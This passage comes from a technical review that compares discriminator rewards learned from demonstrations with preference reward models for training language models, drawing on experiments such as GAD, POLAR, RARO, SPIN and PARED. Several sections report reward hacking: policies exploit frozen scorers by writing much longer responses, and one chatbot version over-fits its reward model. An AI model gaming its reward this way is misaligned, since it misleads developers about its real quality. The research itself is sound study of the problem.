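For tasks with a definite answer, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used both expert and policy solutions on each side, so neither source's style could identify the favourable side. The favourable examples were the expert's worked solutions and any policy solutions that reached the same final answer. The unfavourable examples were the remaining policy solutions and expert solutions that they had deliberately corrupted, for example by changing a number or reversing an arithmetic sign.

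They tested these changes step by step with Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions. The last column gives the chance that the scorer rates a correct solution above a wrong one, whereas the AUC figures above measure how well a scorer recognizes the source of a text.

| How the scorer's examples were labelled | Policy's accuracy after training | Gain from best-of-16, in points | Correct above wrong |
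|---|---|---|---|
| By origin | 31% | 4 | 62% |
| By agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | 8 | 77% |
| + altered numbers | 58% | 10 | 78% |
| + swapped numbers | 56% | 15 | 84% |
| + altered arithmetic signs | 56% | 18 | 85% |

With labels based on origin, the scorer still ranked solutions somewhat better than chance, and its scores correlated with correctness at 0.18. Answer agreement raised this correlation to 0.47, and the full set of corruptions to 0.54. The correlation with the solution's format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

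The best-of-16 gains aren't strictly comparable, because each scorer ranked solutions from the policy it had trained. The same is true of the largest gain in the main experiments, 17.4 points, which came from a policy that reached only 38.4% accuracy after training on rewards for every token. Reranking raised its accuracy to 55.7%, still well below the 70.1% that plain supervised fine-tuning achieved. Overall, reranking improved accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and reward type, sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

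In another test, Fanconi and colleagues introduced one error into a correct solution by Qwen2.5 7B and left the final answer unchanged. For scorers that rated every token, the sharpest drop in reward fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The scorers were responding to something other than authorship, though their training had included similar artificial errors.

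These results don't show that ordinary source labels can match this performance. In the row for labels based on origin, the scorer ranked solutions only weakly. If a policy's solution counts as favourable because its answer agrees with the expert's, the label describes correctness rather than origin. This method also needs a final answer to compare, which stories and advice don't have.

### Learning from many models

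A discriminator that always compares the same two sources can succeed by learning one model's habits. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, avoided this by using many language models as sources. Their scorer, POLAR, reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and learns in two stages:

1. One model writes two responses to a prompt, and a different model writes a third. One response of the matching pair becomes the reference. The scorer learns, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to rate the other response by the same model above the outsider's.
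2. People rank three responses that all come from one model. The best becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to rate the runner-up above the worst.

The first stage uses only source labels, but the right answer depends on the reference, so no model's style is always favoured. The scorer has to learn many of the ways models' responses can differ, and some of these presumably concern quality.

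Dou and colleagues then left out parts of the method and used the resulting scorers to train InternLM3-8B, an open-weight model. The table gives its average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Training of the scorer | 1.8B scorer | 7B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings, no reference response | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings with a reference response | 59.45 | 60.76 |
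| Source labels first, then human rankings with a reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pretraining on source labels added 3.2 points with the smaller scorer and 2.4 with the larger one. Learning the differences between models therefore helped the scorer reward a single model's responses, though part of the gain may come from training on much more text. Dou and colleagues also found that scorers without this pretraining were competitive at predicting human preferences, even though they worked less well as reward signals.

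POLAR doesn't show that source labels are enough by themselves, because every scorer in the table was also trained on human rankings of responses from a single model. Source labels can teach a scorer to notice differences, but POLAR still relied on people to decide which of those differences made a response better.

### How much the scores can be trusted

The evidence shows that a discriminator trained to tell two sources apart can also rank one model's outputs to some extent. How well it does this depends on how much the sources overlap and which of their differences it can detect. A high AUC can come from differences that are useful for ranking or from ones that aren't, so it is a poor guide to whether a discriminator will make a good reward. A more direct check is to have a judge rank several policy responses to each of a few hundred prompts and measure how often the discriminator agrees.

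## Is it the pairwise loss or the pairwise judgement?

A pairwise loss doesn't need a pairwise judgement. GAD's discriminator trains with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a preference reward model. Chi and colleagues call its training pairs preference pairs, although no judge has expressed a preference.

Nor do quality labels have to come in pairs. Users of a chatbot can give single responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from 2024, trains a policy on labels of this kind. That gives four combinations of loss and label:

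| | Source labels | Quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise loss (each text separately) | SeqGAN, PARED | KTO, thumbs-up ratings |
| Pairwise loss (two texts together) | GAD | Preference reward models |

With unlimited data and a flexible scorer, what the scorer learns depends on the label and hardly at all on the loss. On source labels, both losses lead to the log-density ratio, as shown earlier, and Wiliński and colleagues point out that this also holds for demonstration-policy pairs like those used in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Something similar is true of quality labels. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(u(x, y) − h(x)), where u is the response's utility and h is the user's standard for that prompt. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score equals u(x, y) − h(x). Since h is the same for every response to the prompt, it drops out of the advantages,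 just as the constant in the Bradley-Terry solution does.

If the pairwise loss helps, it must therefore be because real training falls short of this ideal. Source labels don't directly compare policy responses with each other, and a pairwise loss can't add those comparisons.

### What a reference can add

A pairwise loss cancels differences in difficulty between prompts. Suppose the scorer's only input is a response's quality on a ten-point scale. On an easy prompt the demonstration rates 9 and the policy's response 8, and on a hard prompt they rate 5 and 4. The demonstration is always one point better, but no single threshold separates the sources, because the policy's 8 is higher than the demonstration's 5. A logistic regression with the cross-entropy loss gives a weight of only about 0.24 per point of quality. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference within each pair, which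 is always one point, so training keeps increasing the weight until something such as regularization stops it.

GRPO would divide out this difference in scale. But when quality has such a small weight, noise or a stylistic feature can easily outweigh it. A large model can probably judge a prompt's difficulty from the prompt itself, so the benefit should shrink as scorers improve.

The reference helps only while the scorer is learning. Subtracting the demonstration's score from the reward would change nothing in GRPO, because all the responses in a group have the same demonstration.

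The other argument for a reference applies when a policy's outputs have become similar to the demonstrations. A classifier that sees one text at a time then has little evidence to judge by, while one that sees an output and a demonstration together can still look for small differences between them.

### RankGAN and the relativistic discriminator

Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, applied this idea to text soon after SeqGAN. They argued that a yes-or-no verdict was too restrictive for something as varied as language. Their system, RankGAN, replaces the classifier with a ranker that works as follows:

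1. A convolutional network turns each sentence into a vector.
2. The ranker measures the cosine similarity between the sentence and a human-written reference.
3. It multiplies the similarity by a constant γ, exponentiates the result, and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all the sentences in a comparison set.
4. It averages the result over several references.

The ranker learns to place human sentences above generated ones, and the generator learns to reverse that order. In the test on synthetic data, the comparison set held one real and one generated sentence. For a single reference, the ranking score is then the sigmoid of γ times the difference between the two sentences' similarities to that reference, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

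RankGAN scored 8.25 on SeqGAN's synthetic benchmark, against 8.74 for SeqGAN (lower is better). Fifty-seven Chinese speakers rated RankGAN's poems 4.52 out of 10 on average, SeqGAN's 3.58 and human poems 6.69. Lin and colleagues suggest that relative scores ease the problem of vanishing gradients, but they changed the scorer's design along with the loss, so the results don't separate the effects of the two changes. The benchmark gain is much smaller than the one Caccia and colleagues later got just by lowering a likelihood-trained model's temperature. RankGAN also wrote without prompts, so its comparisons couldn't have helped by cancelling out differences in prompt difficulty.

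Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) gave a fuller argument, using image GANs, in *The relativistic discriminator*. A standard discriminator can end up rating every image in a batch as almost certainly real, even though half are fake. Suppose a real image scores 8 and a fake one 7. The cross-entropy loss multiplies the fake image's contribution to the gradient by σ(7), about 0.999, but the real image's by 1 − σ(8), about 0.0003, so the discriminator learns almost nothing more about what real images look like. The relativistic loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss on real-fake pairs, multiplies both contributions by 1 − σ(1), about 0.27.

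The experiments gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the pairwise loss beat the standard one in only two of six training setups. It helped more on pictures of cats, where training was harder. The standard GAN's error measure (lower is better) ranged from 17 to 311 across checkpoints, while the pairwise version's ranged from 19 to 42. A variant that compares each image's score with the average score of the opposite kind, real or fake, also trained on larger pictures, where the standard GAN failed. Jolicoeur-Martineau used a single random seed throughout, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

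### Changing only the loss

In the cleanest test for language models, Chi and colleagues trained the discriminator for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student with each loss on the same source labels.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD with cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD with Bradley-Terry loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |

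The pairwise loss added 1.0 point over cross-entropy on the main test and 1.5 elsewhere. These gains are small, but they make up most of GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which adversarial training with cross-entropy barely beat.

The difference probably doesn't come from squashing scores into probabilities, because the sigmoid appears only inside the loss and the student's reward is the raw score. Chi and colleagues credit the Bradley-Terry loss with more stable discriminator training. They tested one student and report no error bars. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, subject to a limit on response length, which makes gaps of about a point harder to trust.

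### A critic that can declare a tie

GAD's discriminator still scores each text separately and compares only the resulting numbers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, let the scorer read both texts at once. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses one language model as both policy and critic:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes 16 answers.
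2. The critic reads the question, one of these answers and an expert's answer, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, about 0.55 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
5. One GRPO update trains the model in both roles.

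Cai and colleagues introduced ties because, once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic can only guess, and without ties the policy would get a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The critic gets 0.55 for a tie, so it does better to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy then gets 0.6 for every answer, and all the advantages are zero. The tie option replaces a random update with no update, which makes training more stable but gives the policy nothing new to learn from.

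Ties can also carry information earlier in training. In the mathematics experiments, the expert's answer contained only the final result, and the critic didn't see the policy's reasoning. A correct policy answer is therefore practically identical to the expert's, which makes a tie the natural verdict, while a wrong one gives the critic an error to find. This makes the reward close to a check for correctness, even though the labels record only which answer came from the expert. The critic's tie rate settled at about 70% of comparisons.

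Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 29.6% of the test problems, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 35.7%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| Pairs, but no ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
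| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| Critic trains only on current answers | 35.4% |

Judging one answer at a time lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But that version, as Cai and colleagues define it, also has no tie option. Compared more fairly, with the version that uses pairs without ties, it is only 1.7 points worse. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems alone, so this experiment can't establish that pairing by itself helps. The critic's reasoning mattered at least as much. Without it, the critic declared a tie every time and the policy stopped learning.

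The full method did well against other ways of learning from the same demonstrations. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Another was poetry, scored by how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than a human poet's.

| Task and model size | Best alternative without an answer checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
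| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Poetry is the most informative case, because people wrote the demonstrations and the critic couldn't rely on matching answers. But the rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues did not compare RARO with a preference reward model.

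They also used the trained critic to choose among the policy's own outputs in a knockout tournament. The critic had trained only on pairs containing one expert answer, yet choosing among 16 candidates raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. In poetry, the same procedure left the win rate at 25.0% and raised the average quality score only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. So the critic could compare two policy answers on a task where the expert's answer was also the correct one, but it was much less useful where an answer's source is not a reliable guide to its quality.

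A reference response can help with quality labels too. In the POLAR experiments described earlier, adding one to human rankings raised the trained policy's average score by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

### Preference losses without a separate scorer

Developers can also apply a pairwise loss to source labels directly, with the policy as its own scorer. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in rounds. The current model writes a response y′ to each prompt, and a new version trains to prefer the human response y. The score of any text is

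λ log(p_new(text) / p_old(text))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities the two versions give it and λ is a constant. Training widens the gap between the scores of y and y′, and the new version then becomes the opponent for the next round. With the logistic loss, each round is DPO with the demonstration as the preferred response.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's average benchmark score peaked in the second round and then fell. They attribute the decline to the pairwise loss. If y′ is identical to y, the two scores cancel and the loss is log 2 regardless of the model's parameters, so the loss does nothing to stop the model from drifting. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) identifies the same weakness and a mismatch between what SPIN optimizes and how the model generates text.

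The remedy in SPACE is to classify each text separately. For a text that appears equally often on both sides, with score r, the loss is

−log σ(r) − log σ(−r)

This is lowest at r = 0, where the model leaves the text's probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues report stable training and better results than SPIN's. Their method, trained on 50,000 human responses, also beat supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 responses.

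The argument about identical texts is limited, because two long responses are almost never identical. If y and y′ are different texts from the same distribution, the average pairwise loss is still lowest when the model doesn't change. But the labels are then effectively random, so with a limited number of pairs, the model can learn from accidental differences.

This is the opposite of GAD's result, where the pairwise loss worked better. One likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount. That is harmless in a separate scorer used with GRPO, but when the policy is its own scorer, a shift changes the probability of real text. The demonstration and the policy's response can then both become less likely while the gap between them grows.

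Wiliński and colleagues used DPO as a baseline for PARED, with GPT-5.1's demonstrations as the preferred responses and saved responses from a Qwen policy as the rejected ones. Starting from the original Qwen model, DPO produced a policy that won 46.9% of decided comparisons with that model, so it brought no improvement. Starting from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, DPO reached 82.0%, but fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%, and the 95% intervals overlap. PARED, which trains a separate scorer with the pointwise loss, did better from both starting points. It also did better from both with Gemma, where DPO reached 47.1% and 54.2%.

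These baselines are weak evidence against the pairwise loss. DPO trained for 250 steps on fixed pairs, while PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh responses and had a judge's ratings among its features. In the run that started from the original Qwen model, 43% of comparisons were ties, compared with 17% after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that DPO had barely changed the model.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on expert-policy pairs, sampling new responses each time, but this did not reliably improve results. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model they started from had an accuracy of 40.7%, which fell to 40.4% after the first round and 32.2% after the third. Results on poetry were erratic. The 3-billion-parameter model's quality score rose to 69.8 in the third round, close to RARO's 71.9, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 48.6 to 10.3 in the second.

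### How much the loss explains

The pairwise loss probably explains part of the progress from early discriminators to GAD, since GAD with cross-entropy hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning. It explains the advantage of preference reward models much less convincingly. If the loss were the main cause, giving a discriminator the same loss should remove most of its problems, yet GAD still produced groups of responses with nearly identical scores.

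Changing the label can matter far more. Fanconi and colleagues raised accuracy by 25 points by labelling examples by answer agreement instead of origin. But mathematics has unusually clear quality labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stories or advice.

None of these experiments covers all four cells of the table with the same policy and prompts. In a direct test, a judge would choose between pairs of responses from one policy. One scorer would be trained on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and another with cross-entropy to classify each response separately as chosen or rejected. Two more scorers would be trained on demonstrations and policy responses, one with each loss. Reinforcement learning against each of the four scorers would show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the judge.

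## Does retraining keep each scorer informative?

Developers often freeze a preference reward model before reinforcement learning begins, whereas most of the discriminators described so far were still trained on the policy's new responses. A study that compares the two kinds of label may therefore also be comparing a fixed scorer with an updated one. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of updating, researchers have to freeze some discriminators and keep training some preference reward models on new comparisons.

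### What happens to a frozen discriminator

Chi and colleagues tested whether Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) needs to keep updating its discriminator. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses for one epoch, trained a discriminator against that student for two epochs, and then used the discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average length. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps of ordinary GAD, which trains the discriminator alongside the student.

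The frozen discriminator was trained on outputs from only one version of the student. If that version rarely wrote 1,300-token answers, the discriminator did not learn to score them low. Frozen preference reward models fail the same way when a policy drifts from their training data.

Wiliński and colleagues ran a more closely matched test with PARED, whose discriminator scores each response from eight numbers, including its length. They fitted the discriminator the same way at the start of two runs, then froze it in one and refitted it before scoring each new batch in the other. Both policies started from Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens.

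| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean response length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model, without ties | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning alone had reached a 79.0% win rate, so training against the frozen discriminator made the policy worse. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, the one trained against the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of the decided comparisons.

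The discriminator's coefficients show that the policy could exploit it by writing longer responses. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds that a response is a demonstration for adult readers and 2.1 for children, which multiplies the odds by roughly 11 for adults and 8 for children. These figures count only the terms for length and its square, and interactions between length and the other features change the exact effect.

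An AUC below 0.5 means the discriminator usually scores the policy's responses above the demonstrations. At 0.076, it scores a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would give an AUC of 0.5, so a much lower value means the policy has moved past the demonstrations in some direction the discriminator rewards. The reward is pushing the policy the wrong way, as in over-optimization of a preference score. This differs from saturation, where scores become equal, because scores within a group may still vary widely.

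Developers can use AUC as a warning sign. They can compute it from demonstrations they already have, without asking a judge, and a fall far below 0.5 shows that the rising reward no longer reflects imitation. A value near 0.5 is harder to interpret. In the refitted run, the policy's overall distance from the demonstrations on the eight features grew, although its responses improved.

### When refitting matters

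The frozen discriminator did much less damage when the policy started from the original Qwen model. The policy's responses didn't grow as much in length, and its win rate was 67.0%, compared with 72.1% for the refitted version. In a direct comparison, the refitted version won 53.4% of decided cases, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 57.8%, so the judge's choices didn't clearly favor either version.

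The difference may be due to how far each model's text was from real text at the start. When the refitted runs began, the AUC was 0.831 for the original model but only 0.522 for the fine-tuned one. A discriminator fitted to the fine-tuned policy had few differences between its text and real text to learn from, so its coefficients may have been a poor guide once the policy changed. Wiliński and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

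Refitting also mattered little once length, which the model could exploit, was removed from the features. From the original model, the win rate was 83.2% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. From the fine-tuned model, the rates were 83.7% and 84.6%. The intervals overlap in both cases.

That remedy is hard to apply to a discriminator that reads the full text, as GAD's does. The developer can't remove every feature that a policy might exploit, and often won't know in advance which one the policy will use. Refitting the discriminator can correct a shortcut after the policy starts using it, because the policy's new responses become negative examples.

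### The cost of a moving target

Each policy update changes the log-density ratio that the discriminator must estimate. A discriminator that learns only from the newest responses can also lose what it learned about older ones. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student model that can produce a correct answer, a made-up answer or an unhelpful refusal. If an update makes the student switch from made-up answers to refusals, made-up answers disappear from the discriminator's training data. The discriminator may then stop penalizing them, although the student can easily return to them.

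To fix this, they keep old policy responses in the discriminator's training data and leave the rest of GAD unchanged. Once a pool of up to 4,096 recent comparisons holds enough, half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool and the other half is new. After each step, the new comparisons enter the pool and the oldest drop out. The student still learns only from the scores of its new responses.

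Old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator gets no more training than in ordinary GAD. The pool covers about 16 steps of a run with 748 adversarial updates, so the old responses are still fairly recent.

Keeping them changes the discriminator's target as well as its noise. In the earlier example, the teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. Here, the pool contains equal shares of A and B. The first row below is Ma and colleagues' example, and the others apply the same formula.

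| Policy's current share of A | A's lead over B, new responses only | A's lead over B, half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.77 |

The pool of past responses makes the discriminator's scores change less when the policy suddenly writes A too rarely. But when the policy matches the teacher, the discriminator still gives A a higher score, because half of its negative examples come from a policy that wrote A less often. Training on these scores can therefore make the policy write A more often than the teacher does for a while. As newer responses fill the pool, A's advantage shrinks towards zero, so old negatives only delay the point where the scores become equal.

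Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the average squared error in the reward if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it introduces. They assume this condition holds and don't measure it during training. Their evidence for the method comes from experiments in which they trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds each. The table shows scores averaged over four sets of prompts, where 50 means parity with a reference answer.

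| Student and judge | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with old responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, judged by Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

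Adding old responses to GAD improved its results by 1.0 to 2.0 points. For the Qwen student, this change helped more than the step from supervised fine-tuning to GAD, according to both Qwen judges' scores. The method also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these aren't independent tests because they share prompts and student responses.

The discriminator's accuracy also varied less with the pool. In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above a new student response just before each update. Mean accuracy was similar, at 89.4% for GAD and 90.3% with the pool, but the standard deviation over time fell from 8.7 to 6.8 points, and dips below 50% fell from six to one. Part of the difference may come from the students, since each discriminator judged responses from a different one.

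In another test, both discriminators scored the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. Their rankings within a prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool had therefore changed the order of some answers, which GRPO can't undo. No judge ranked these answers, so it is unknown which discriminator ordered them better.

Other results support keeping old examples. In Cai and colleagues' RARO experiments, accuracy fell when the critic trained only on current answers. PARED's refitted discriminator gives half its weight to the initial data and most of the rest to responses from the last few steps, so its success is evidence for mixing old and new responses. Wiliński and colleagues report no run that used only new responses.

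### New comparisons for preference reward models

Old preference labels don't shift the target in this way, so a developer can keep every old comparison as long as the judge's standards don't change. In the usual procedure, described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the developer samples two responses from the current policy, asks the judge to choose between them, adds the pair to all earlier ones, and refits the reward model before updating the policy.

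Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an early example of repeated retraining at Anthropic, where preference models and policies were updated about once a week with new human feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that one round isn't enough because the initial policy mostly writes low-quality responses, and a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable once the policy improves. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) says that Claude and Meta's Llama series have used repeated rounds successfully.

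Accounts differ on how often reward models are retrained in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations collect preferences once and train the reward model on that fixed set. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers of production systems rarely stop after a single pass and repeatedly update both the preference data and the reward models. Both may be right, since published experiments are usually shorter and cheaper than developing a commercial model.

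### How much new comparisons help

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter judge. In each round, the judge compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps.

After the first round, the judge's score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that were restarted each round kept positive scores at large distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the judge's narrowed from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third.

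Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because it used more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total number of comparisons constant, sampling from every round worked only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone.

New labels didn't reliably restore a policy that had already deteriorated. When each round continued from the previous policy, the judge's average score for the policy stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its responses had also become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of responses to learn from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy each round was more reliable, but it discarded the previous round's progress.

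Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested more frequent updates at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human judge. They compared four schedules:

- collecting all the comparisons from the initial policy and training one reward model;
- collecting comparisons from the latest policy and retraining from scratch after every 25,600 choices;
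- updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices;
- doing the same, but asking the judge about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain.

To measure uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added 200 small networks to the reward model, in pairs that give 100 different estimates of each reward. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the algorithm chose the pair whose likely winner varied most across these estimates. This avoids using a label on two answers that differ only in wording.

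All three schedules with updates beat the frozen reward model. The one that also chose uncertain pairs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the frozen model's performance with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both frequent updates and better-chosen pairs, so updating alone would achieve less. The simulated judge also had perfectly stable preferences and supplied the final evaluation, which made the task easier than it would be with human judges.

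Frequent updates can also make training unstable, even when the labels are current. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each response's reward signal in the policy update. Without the constant, the signal is the response's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so the signals for the two responses in a pair add up to zero.

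In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe developing 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta. They trained reward models on annotators' comparisons and drew on recent conversations for each new version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests.

The twelfth version was the exception. The reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. The share of users who engaged with the chatbot hardly changed, while engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-fitted the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep the policy's win rate near 60% and below 65%. Retraining the reward model between versions did not rule out exploitation within one round of training.

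These results show that new comparisons can extend a preference reward model's useful range, but not that a preference reward model lasts longer than a discriminator between updates. Chi and colleagues' student exploited a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, but the two studies used different models, learning rates and tasks. A fair test would freeze both kinds of scorer at the same point and train the same policy against each.

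### What each update costs

A discriminator gets new labels whenever the policy generates a response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, argue for source labels mainly on the grounds that half of the discriminator's training examples are new in each round and no person has to rank them. In GAD's main experiments, which used 200,000 demonstrations, eight responses per prompt and two adversarial epochs, the discriminator received about 3.2 million new comparisons at no labelling cost.

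The demonstrations still cost money, whether people write them or a developer pays for a teacher model's output. Training two language models together also takes more memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments with 1.4-billion-parameter models on a single processor, so they had to update the generator one example at a time.

A preference reward model needs a judgement for every new comparison. *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated human labelling expensive and slow, and the delay matters because a policy can train for thousands of steps while people label a batch. Retraining also requires more computation. In Wolf and colleagues' best method, the training data grows with every round, and Asghari and colleagues note that retraining from scratch becomes impractical as rounds get shorter.

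However, the number of labels is a poor guide to the total cost. A discriminator needs constant updates partly because its target keeps changing, whereas a preference reward model can reuse old comparisons and needs new ones only for cases it hasn't yet learned. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 20,000 well-chosen comparisons produced a large gain. That makes repeated human labelling plausible for a large developer, although noisy or inconsistent judges would increase the number of comparisons needed.

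An AI judge removes most of the delay and can compare responses at almost any point in training. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the judge's labels may inherit its biases. If the judge overrates confident answers, for example, every new batch will teach the reward model to do the same. Developers therefore still need some human comparisons, or another independent check, to find the judge's errors.

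## How far can each signal improve a model?

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers have usually fine-tuned the policy to predict each next token in a set of demonstrations. A discriminator uses the same demonstrations and adds no new human judgement, so any further improvement must come from something that next-token prediction didn't capture. Preference labels add information because the demonstrations don't show which of two policy responses a judge would choose.

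### The likelihood argument

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, argue that adversarial training of a language model is mostly a roundabout way of maximizing likelihood. Their simplest example is a model that picks every word independently. A developer can fit it by counting the words in real text. With adversarial training, the developer would instead generate text, notice that "the" appears too rarely, raise its probability and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches the same word frequencies.

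The general argument starts with a discriminator f that gives each text a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for suspected fakes. Its advantage, a, is its average on the model's text minus its average on real text. If a is positive, the developer can build a better model by making suspicious texts less likely:

q′(x) = q(x) exp(−a f(x)) / Z

Here q(x) is the old model's probability for text x, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The new model's average log-loss on real text is at least a²/2 lower than the old model's. For example, if f flags 60% of the model's text and 10% of real text, a is 0.5. The guaranteed improvement is then 0.125 nats per text, and the actual improvement is about 0.22.

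Any difference a discriminator can detect between real text and a model's output could also be captured by a model that assigns real text a higher likelihood. Conversely, if another model has a lower log-loss, then under mild conditions comparing the two models' probabilities for a text gives a discriminator that does better than chance.

Calculating Z for whole texts would require summing over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this by using discriminators that judge only the next token after a real opening, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. They tried one such correction on SeqGAN, using its own discriminator, and the generator's likelihood improved by at least the predicted amount.

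The argument depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the developer can compute the model's probabilities, which is easy for language models but hard for most image generators. The second is that the model is flexible enough to incorporate what the discriminator has learned. Making a neural network slightly larger is enough for this, so the practical advice is to train a larger model with ordinary methods.

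Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, remove the discriminator from the training procedure. They prove for recurrent networks that if a discriminator of limited size could tell the model's next k tokens from real ones, a somewhat larger network could incorporate it and reach a lower loss. So if enlarging the network yields almost no improvement, no such discriminator exists. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, and its bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with k. Real models fall short of this ideal, and discriminators can often recognize their text.

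### When the model can't match the data

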